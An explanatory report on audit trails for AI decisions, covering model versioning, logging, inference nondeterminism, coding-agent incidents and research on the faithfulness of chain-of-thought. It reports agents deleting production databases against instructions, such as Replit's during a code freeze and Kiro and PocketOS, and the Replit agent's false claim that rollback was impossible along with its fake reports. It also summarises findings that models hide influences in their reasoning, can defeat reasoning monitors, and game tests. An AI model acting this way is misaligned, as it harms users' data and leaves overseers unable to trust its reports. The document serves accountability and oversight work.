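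The published prompt history does not prove that Grok received that text. A week earlier, Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison read the published prompts and guessed that two lines were the cause, including an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then blamed different lines, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that line in the published history. If xAI's account is right, Willison had blamed the wrong lines despite carefully checking the public record.

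xAI explained that the lines were old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other software at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought them back, and they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI identified them by experiments that included ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes. Only someone who has the text the model actually received can do that. Willison noted that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and suggested that the copy should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use.

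An accurate copy of the prompt records only one of the things that control a chatbot. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that other controls, such as further training, were responsible. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, replied "Good point" to a request for more openness about those controls.

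A prompt's effect also depends on the model. After the July incident, Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change of prompt could not push other companies' models into such replies. An investigator who had only the prompt might test it on a different model, get harmless answers and wrongly rule out the prompt as a cause.

### Three faults under the same model names

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic ran Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. It sold access directly and through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in this setup.

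| Fault | Models | Share of requests | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour | From 5 August; last fixes in place by 18 September |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 25 August to 2 September |
| The software sometimes dropped the best next word | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | From 25 or 26 August; reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

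Anthropic's routing software sent some short requests to servers being prepared for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers unintentionally caused many more requests to be misrouted. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some had far more, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The share of requests misrouted never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

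A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one of the likely ones. A configuration mistake on servers with Google's chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error.

To save time, Anthropic's software used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also behaved differently when engineers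 turned on debugging tools, and Anthropic never managed to reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

A customer who logged only the model name would have recorded `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` for Opus 4.1 before, during and after the days when it produced stray characters. Each entry would have been correct because the weights had not changed, so a search of the log for a version change would have found nothing.

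A Thai word in a stored answer would have been good evidence that something was wrong. A misrouted answer was harder to recognise because it was only lower in quality, and a customer might have blamed their own prompt.

Anthropic's engineers had trouble too. Their tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately link them to that day's routing change. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited their access to conversations users had not submitted as feedback. The rules are reasonable, but they mean a customer shouldn't count on the provider to examine a bad answer. The customer's own copy may be the only one available to an investigator.

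### Changes in the software around the model

In April 2026 Anthropic reported another decline, this time in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the API, the interface through which customers' own programs call the models, was not affected. Anthropic found three causes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
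- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

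A log with the effort setting and the system prompt would have shown two of these changes. The lost reasoning was harder to detect because Claude Code sent an instruction with each request for Anthropic's servers to keep only the latest block of reasoning. A log of the conversation could therefore have looked complete even though the model was not using all of it. To catch this, a customer would have had to save the whole request, including the settings sent alongside the text.

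Detailed logs helped one user establish that Claude's behaviour had changed, but not why. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, with 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic did not confirm every claim in her report, but that the symptoms she described closely matched the company's account.

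Anthropic's staff missed the problems in testing partly because many of them used different builds of Claude Code from the public. The company now plans to have more staff use the public build, to test every system prompt change more broadly and to introduce risky changes gradually. It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.

### What the version record needs

These incidents show that "version" has to mean the whole arrangement that produced an answer. For the loan agent, the record might look like this:

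| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | `claude-sonnet-4-5` | Shows what the bank asked for |
| Model reported by the provider | `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | Shows which weights the name stood for that day |
| Exact prompt sent | Full text, stored under its hash | Would have shown the lines missing from xAI's published prompts |
| Tool definitions | Credit search, edition 4; repayment calculator, edition 2 | A new description can change which tool the agent picks |
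| Sampling and effort settings | Temperature 0; effort high | Would have shown the lower default in Claude Code |
| Software and route | Loan agent 3.2, called through Amazon Bedrock | Narrows down which faults could have affected the answer |
| Latest change and approval | Prompt edition 14: written by P. Osei, approved by M. Lang, live from 2 March, 09:00 UTC | Would show an unapproved change such as Grok's |

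*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a research tool that already records most of this. Hagar built it to test how an agent's instructions, tools and stored memories affect its behaviour. TRACE saves the system prompt, everything the model is given before each call, the request as sent, and every tool definition and tool call. It also saves the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported.

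Hagar's experiment shows why the exact text matters. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from a fixed set of search results. In some runs, the agent also had a one-sentence memory that the user liked to read a particular publisher. That sentence made the publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. The system prompt and the question were the same with and without it. A bank that stored only its prompt template would have no record of a similar note that the software had added about one applicant.

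Tool definitions belong in the record for the same reason. Hagar cites research in which agents chose a tool more often after someone made its description longer or more positive. TRACE also stays on one release of its underlying software and blocks a feature that would load any instruction files on the researcher's computer. In an office, such a file could become part of the prompt without anyone's approval.

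The change record should give the old and new wording, the reason for the change, the author, the approver, and the times when the change went live and was withdrawn. An emergency fix may have no approver, but it should still be recorded, with "none" entered as the approver. Keeping prompts in the same system as program code makes this fairly easy, because that system already records who changed which line. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a tool, added in September 2026, that sets up a customer's agents from files kept in such a system. But, as with Grok, the files show only what the agent was supposed to receive, so the bank also needs the text its software sent.

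Recording all this need not take much space. A bank that sends the same system prompt 10,000 times can store it once and put its hash in each entry, much as a trading firm reports only an algorithm's identifying code.

### Aliases and retired models

The weights behind a model alias can change while the alias stays the same. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The name `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` always refers to the same weights, but `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated version and would refer to a new one if Anthropic released it.

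Starting with the 4.6 models, Anthropic leaves the date out of the model name, and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed version. An investigator could easily misread an old log, because a name that differs by only one digit can be an alias rather than a fixed version. Some older aliases were easier to spot because they ended in "-latest", as Anthropic explained in 2025.

Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a function that customers can use to look up which model version an alias stands for. The software should save the result when it makes the decision. If the bank waited until the complaint in November, it would learn what the alias pointed to then, which may not be the version used for the decision.

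Even a fixed model version guarantees only that the weights stay the same. Anthropic warns that the software that routes requests, the safety filters and token selection can all change under the same version name. Two of the 2025 faults were in routing and token selection.

Providers also withdraw old models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a deprecated model as one that still works but has a retirement date, after which requests to it fail. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, both affected by the 2025 faults, stopped accepting requests after 15 June 2026, according to *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation company Make. Opus 4.1 was retired on 5 August, a year after the date in its name.

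If the loan agent had used Opus 4.1 in March 2026, the bank could no longer have rerun the case in the ordinary way by November, although it would have to keep the loan file until about April 2028. Researchers can apply to Anthropic for continued access to Opus 4.1, but a bank answering a complaint may not qualify.

Using a newer model doesn't solve the problem, because its weights are different. The original settings may also be unavailable. In August 2026 Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the main functions of its Python library. Some newer models also restrict what an investigator can replay. Claude Fable 5.1 checks whether anything before a saved block of reasoning has changed. If an investigator edits one line of the system prompt to see whether it caused the refusal, some accounts will get an error unless they drop the saved reasoning. Either way, the investigator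 can't repeat the original case with only that line changed.

### Why the same request can give a different answer

Even if the model is still available, a rerun may not reproduce the original answer. Language models usually choose each token partly at random. Identical requests often produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and the answer should be the same every time.

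The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in September 2025 and described the results in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Its researchers gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but each token depends on the earlier ones, so a small difference can change the rest of the text. Further splits produced the 80 versions.

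This happens because computers round these numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234 and rounds this to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference like this can decide which one ranks higher.

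The order changes because a server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up the sums. So a request can get a different answer depending on how busy the server is. To repeat the loan recommendation exactly, the bank might have to recreate the number of other requests its provider was handling at 14:01 that day in March.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang, a free program for running models (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). An organisation that runs its own model can use this option and keep the weights for as long as it likes. It also needs to record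 its hardware, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the type and number of chips can change the answers.

Rerunning a case can still show how typical a recommendation was. If the bank reran the application 100 times and the agent recommended refusal 97 times, the March recommendation was probably typical of that setup. If it recommended refusal 55 times, the applicant would have good reason to complain that chance had played a large part. But only the stored original output can show what the agent wrote in March and what the loan officer read before she approved the recommendation.

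### What a customer cannot record

Customers of a hosted model can save what they send and receive, but they normally can't see which server or chip handled a request, how large the batch was, or which versions of the routing software, safety filters and token selection were in use. Some providers also hide part of the model's output. Willison noted that users of Grok 4 could not see its reasoning. People who use a finished product such as Grok on X may not be able to see the system prompt either.

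Suppose a bank had sent 500 Sonnet 4 requests directly to Anthropic during the worst hour on 31 August 2025. At the average rate, about 80 would have gone to the wrong servers, though the real number could have been much higher or lower because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. If the bank had recorded the time and model for each request, it could have found all 500, but it would have had to recheck every one because it could not have identified the misrouted ones. If it had instead sent the requests through Vertex AI and logged that, it could have concluded that this fault had probably not affected any of them.

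A provider could close much of this gap by returning a code with each answer that identifies the serving setup. The code need not reveal the hardware or software, as long as the provider records what each code means. After a fault, the provider could publish the affected codes, and the bank could search its log for them and reopen only those cases.

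## Replit and Amazon: reconstructing what a coding agent did

A record of the model and prompt is not enough once an agent has changed something outside the conversation. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. That December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro agent make changes, and one service went down. The public evidence on the Replit incident is mostly screenshots of a chat, while the evidence on the Amazon incident consists of unnamed employees' accounts and the company's denials.

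### The deletion at Replit

Replit's customers build software by telling an agent what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He spent more than 100 hours building an app this way and posted about it on X. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to stop changing the software. The German technology site heise reported that the data was real but the app was a demo.

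In a post on 20 July, quoted in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, the one a live app uses. He called this unacceptable. At the time, Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised.

The command that did the damage is less certain. The agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push`, and news reports repeated this from Lemkin's screenshots. Even if the agent was right, that line doesn't show what ran, because `npm run` starts whatever command the project has stored under the name `db:push`. An investigator would need the stored command and the database's response.

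The order of events is also unclear. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and run the command because the database appeared empty. Either something else had already removed the data, or the agent's query had failed or searched the wrong place. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin wondered whether Replit had deleted the data between two of his sessions. A log with the time and result of each query would have shown which explanation was right.

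### The instructions the agent had

According to heise, the agent's instructions in the project's `replit.md` file were to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr says Lemkin also gave eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze. The Register, however, quotes him mentioning eleven such warnings in a video about other errors, including a database of 4,000 invented people. A stored conversation would show what each warning was about.

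It would also show whether the instructions were in the model's context when it ran the command. As with Grok's published prompts, the file alone doesn't prove that its text reached the model, and in a long session the scaffolding may shorten or drop earlier messages. The agent quoted the directive afterwards, which shows only that it had the text by then.

The freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce it, so the agent still had permission to change the database. An investigator who saw "code freeze active" in a project's notes could wrongly assume that the software had blocked changes.

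### The agent's account of itself

Lemkin questioned the agent after the deletion. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the severity of its conduct at 95 out of 100. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data. Its main statements hold up unevenly against the other evidence:

| The agent's statement | Other evidence | Assessment |
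|---|---|---|
| It deleted production data | Masad confirmed it | Reliable |
| It ran `npm run db:push` | Only the agent's own text in screenshots | Plausible, but needs a command log |
| It broke an instruction to make no changes | The instruction file and Lemkin's account | Well supported |
| It had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible | Lemkin rolled the database back | False |
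| It panicked | None | A log could show an empty query result, but not panic |

The agent's false statement about recovery could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a customer who believed it might have given up on the data. The statement contradicted Replit's own guide, which The Stack quotes as saying that a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and also reverses database changes.

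Lemkin said the agent had lied. Masad instead said that it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The session context would help decide between these explanations. If it included the guide's passage on rollbacks, the agent contradicted information it had been given, but if the passage was missing, the agent probably produced a plausible guess.

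Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should also have challenged the agent's claim to have deleted the database, because that was wrong too. His account is hard to reconcile with Masad's statement, unless he meant that the data was still recoverable.

A confession can therefore suggest where to look, but investigators need to check each statement in it against a record the agent did not write. The score of 95 is not useful as evidence. Whether reasoning written during a task is reliable is a separate question.

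Rolling back a database can also destroy evidence. According to the passage quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards later "AI conversation context" along with the database changes. A customer who restored the data could lose the conversation that explained the deletion, unless the provider kept a copy elsewhere. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV.

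### Kiro and the AWS interruption

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, relies on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes in mid-December, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the setup in which a service runs). The 13-hour interruption affected a system customers use to examine their AWS costs. Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers had also made the changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

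Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected.

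The two accounts are compatible on most points. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, so it accepts that an engineer was using one. In its published reply, it did not mention the reported deletion or state how long the interruption lasted. The accounts conflict most clearly over an earlier incident, which employees linked to another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its later reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event affected a part of Amazon other than AWS, but Amazon did not identify the system in either.

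Amazon's explanation shows why the deletion was possible, but not why a person or the agent chose deletion as the repair. Its comparison with manual work is also weaker than it sounds, because AWS warned in April 2026 security guidance that developers are given broad permissions on the assumption that they will use human judgment, and that an agent with the same permissions can make thousands of calls in seconds without it. Still, Amazon is right that a narrower role (a named set of permissions) would have stopped the deletion whoever attempted it. The most likely explanation is that a person granted too much access and the agent then used it badly. Amazon's internal postmortem may be able to confirm that.

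Summaries written after an incident can also change. Fortune (2026) describes an internal Amazon document about later outages that first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to CNBC, the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon said only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI had not caused it. An investigator would need the earlier wording and the underlying logs to tell whether the edit was a correction.

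### Telling an agent's error from a person's

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a cost-reporting service and the agent deletes the live environment. Four records would help to divide the responsibility:

| Record | Would point to the agent | Would point to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Correct the date setting" | "Rebuild the environment from scratch" |
| Session context | A note said the environment was live | A colleague's note wrongly called it a test copy |
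| Permissions | The role allowed deletion for a documented purpose unrelated to this task | Someone gave the role deletion rights by mistake |
| Approval | The agent described the deletion as a "refresh" | The engineer approved a screen that named the deletion, or had turned approvals off |

One incident can have entries in both columns. If the request was to correct a date and the role mistakenly allowed deletion, the agent and whoever configured the role both erred. The person who configured the role may not be the engineer who used it, so the permission record needs its own author and date.

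The exact request matters when reconstructing what an agent did. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment and tried to fix a mismatched credential. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that it also misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". Yet in a later account, which Business Today reproduces, the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The original message would show which account is right, and if someone did tell the agent to clean up, part of the fault may lie in a vague instruction.

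The interface an agent uses can matter as much as its permissions. PocketOS used the hosting company Railway, whose website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion. The agent used Railway's API, which deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and added the same 48-hour delay to the API. If the log had recorded only "database deleted", a reviewer could not have told from it which interface the agent used.

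### What to capture, step by step

The best place to record an agent's work is the scaffolding, because every tool call and result passes through it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that this software can also include checkpoints for approving actions. For the cost-reporting repair, it should save:

1. **The request.** This means the engineer's exact words, her identity and the time. A summary such as "maintenance task" would lose the difference between a repair and a rebuild.
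2. **The context before each model call.** The text changes after every tool result, so one copy from the start of the session is not enough. The record should include instruction files and retrieved documents as they stood then, and show what the scaffolding shortened or removed.
3. **Each tool call, with its arguments and result.** The arguments are the details of the request, such as which environment to delete. The result includes errors and empty answers. If a short command stands for a longer one, the log needs both, with the times at which the command started and finished.
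4. **The permissions used.** The entry should identify the role, the version of its rules and the resource the command reached. It should link to the record of who granted the access and why.
5. **The approval.** The record should name the person, preserve what the screen showed, and state whether she approved one command or everything in the session. If the agent never asked, the log should say so.
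6. **Links between agents.** If the main agent gives part of the job to a helper, both need identifiers that connect the helper's work to the original request.

Replit's current setup shows why the fourth item must identify the actual resource. According to its documentation, the development and production databases both use a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, with a different value in each environment. If a log kept only the setting's name, an investigator could not tell which database a command had changed. The log should record an identifier for the database, but not its address if the address contains a password.

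The links matter when an error passes from one agent to another. Suppose the main agent asks a helper which environments are unused, the helper wrongly includes the live one, and the main agent deletes it. Without the helper's record, the deletion looks like the main agent's mistake. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, call each such hand-off a potential accountability gap. They also warn that a series of individually authorised steps can have a combined effect that nobody approved, which is a reason to keep the whole sequence, not just the last command.

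The agent should not be able to edit or delete these entries. An agent with all of an engineer's permissions can erase the log if she can. The log also should not depend on the agent's own reports. Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had been covering up faults with fake data and reports even before the deletion.

The main objection to saving everything is that tool results can contain passwords and personal data. A full log of work on Lemkin's database might have created a second copy of the executives' records. The scaffolding can remove passwords before saving and, for large results, keep the query, the number of rows and a hash. But a hash is only useful for checking a copy that someone still has. If a decision depended on the text of a record, the log has to keep that text, with tight limits on who can read it.

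### Why the log shows the engineer's name

When a coding agent runs on an engineer's computer, it usually borrows the credentials already stored there. AWS describes how this works with its own services:

1. The engineer signs in, and her computer holds credentials for a role such as "DeveloperRole".
2. The agent decides to delete a file and sends the request with those credentials.
3. AWS checks that they are valid and that the role allows the deletion.
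4. CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, records the role and the engineer's session.

The entry shows whose permissions the request used, but not whether a person or a model issued the command, as when an agent uses the loan officer's login.

In March 2026 AWS described new markers that separate some agents' requests from those of developers. AWS adds them when an agent works through one of its managed servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. But many coding agents can also run commands directly in a shell, the text window in which engineers type commands. Those requests bypass the MCP server and carry no marker:

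| Who made the request | Role and session in the log | Agent marker |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, in the shell | DeveloperRole, her session | No |
| Agent, through a managed AWS server | DeveloperRole, her session | Yes |
| Agent, in the shell | DeveloperRole, her session | No |

A marker is therefore good evidence that the request came through an agent's tools, but a missing marker doesn't show that a person made it. An organisation may also have to turn on the relevant type of logging to capture these entries. If it runs its own MCP server, the server's code has to add the labels, and anyone who can change the code can change the labels.

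Giving the agent its own role doesn't always make its actions traceable to a person. Teleport, which sells identity software, points out that when many people share a hosted agent, the log may show the agent's role but not who made the request. Each entry needs to record both the agent that acted and the person it acted for. The organisation should also give the agent's role fewer permissions than the engineer's.

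### The same work done by a person

If the engineer had deleted the environment by hand, CloudTrail could show the command, her role and the time, but not whether she had relied on an outdated instruction page, a colleague's remark or her memory of a similar fault. An agent's saved context would include any such page the agent had read, but that wouldn't prove the page led to the deletion.

This difference matters when bad information causes the fault. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) connects a failure of Amazon's retail website to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old internal wiki. A saved context would contain the page as the agent received it, even if someone corrected the wiki the next day. If an engineer had read the page instead, the wiki's server might record that she opened it, but the record of her change to the website normally would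 not include this.

When an engineer follows an agent's advice, the agent's log contains the advice and the wiki page behind it, while the website's log contains the engineer's command. In response to the outages, Amazon planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The sign-off adds a third record, but the senior engineer may see only the proposed change. Storing the agent's session identifier with the change would let the senior engineer and any later investigator find the wiki page.

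## Experiments on stated reasons: how far a written explanation can be trusted

A saved context shows what an agent had read, but an investigator who wants to know why the agent acted will usually turn to the stated reasoning. The refused loan produced up to four written explanations: the text the agent wrote before its recommendation, the reasons in the recommendation, the officer's note and the letter to the applicant.

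Psychologists have tested people's explanations of their own choices for about fifty years, and AI researchers now run similar experiments on language models. Both groups usually change something that influences the choice and then check whether the explanation mentions it.

### People's reasons for ordinary choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier experiments on how well people explain their own behaviour and added several of their own. In one, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

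In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon", which was meant to make them think of Tide when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the share of expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. These statements may well have been true, but they did not explain why the expected answers had become twice as common.

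People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect. In a third experiment, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby, and some of the copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Students reported about the same emotional impact with or without the description, with no measurable difference. Yet 86% of those who had read it said it had made the scene more powerful, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

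Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice often rely on a general idea of what would plausibly influence such a choice, rather than on a memory of how they made it. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is also an obvious one. A loan officer who refuses an application because of a large unpaid debt will probably report that reason correctly. She is less likely to report that the application looked weak because she had just read an unusually strong one.

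The conclusion drew much criticism. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that the review was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the researchers expected. Other psychologists reanalysed a related study and found that people had some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They did not claim that people can never explain a choice accurately.

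Nisbett and Wilson's participants also answered within minutes of choosing. Later research found substantial forgetting and invention when people described afterwards how they had solved a problem. A note the officer typed in March is therefore better evidence than her answer in November, though it still has the weaknesses that Nisbett and Wilson found.

### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test whether people would explain a choice they had not made. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

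In 354 such trials, participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Even when people had unlimited time and the two faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time.

Most people then gave reasons for preferring the face in front of them. Some named a feature that only this face had, so it could not have been why they chose the other one. A few instead described the face they had chosen, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference between the two kinds in emotion, detail or certainty. An investigator therefore can't tell from a confident, detailed note that the reasons in it are genuine.

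Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews with the participants afterwards had ruled out the possibility that they noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. When some of the same researchers repeated the trick with jam and tea, people noticed no more than a third of the swaps. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which extends the method to investments and pensions, reports that many people miss such changes even when researchers take attention and social pressure into account.

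People choosing between two faces have no written criteria and little at stake, whereas a loan officer has a policy and a file to refer to. Johansson and colleagues also raised the possibility that people usually invent reasons for choices they really made, but their data could not settle it.

The result suggests that an investigator should give the officer the original file and ask what she decided before showing her the recorded outcome. If the bank's software had wrongly recorded her approval as a refusal, she might see the record and sincerely explain why she had refused.

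### Hints planted in a model's question

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. To test faithfulness, they ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. A few answers might have changed even without the hint, because identical requests can produce different results.

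Anthropic used this method in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers planted six kinds of hint, including a suggested answer, a visual pattern, information in the question's metadata and clues about how the answer would be graded. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned it in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length isn't a sign of candour either.

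Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, most of them newer than those two. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for 41,832 answers in all. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

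These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of that size could change the order of two similar models, but it can't explain the gap between 40% and 90%, so a bank should not assume that a result for one model applies to another.

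The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Across all 12 models, it was 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's suggestion. A colleague's comment in the loan file, such as "looks like a refusal to me", might influence the loan agent in a similar way. The agent could follow the comment and write only about debt and income. If the bank had saved the full session context, an investigator would at least know that the comment was there.

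Models also give unfaithful reasons on ordinary questions, without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to such questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether applicant A is a greater risk than applicant B, and yes again when asked whether B is a greater risk than A, with a different argument each time. The arguments can't both explain how the model compares the two people. Models trained to reason at length made this kind of mistake less often, but they still made it.

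### The strongest models of 2026

The models in Young's test are not the strongest available. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published about their models' reasoning by mid-October. All three reported that the reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and said the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google said Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models but still legible and informative.

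The companies mostly rely on their own private tests, and Davies and Bearman found no standard method for comparing them. Readers therefore can't calculate a trend from the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a 2026 figure from one company.

If a model can solve a problem without writing down the steps, the log may omit the step that decided the answer. This risk is probably greater for simple tasks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Reading a short credit report is easy for such a model, so its written reasoning may be least informative for the routine decisions that companies most want to automate.

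### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake at Google that made a model's reasoning less informative. During training, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well. The model can therefore learn shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests by changing the tests. Google penalized shortcuts, and in one training run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

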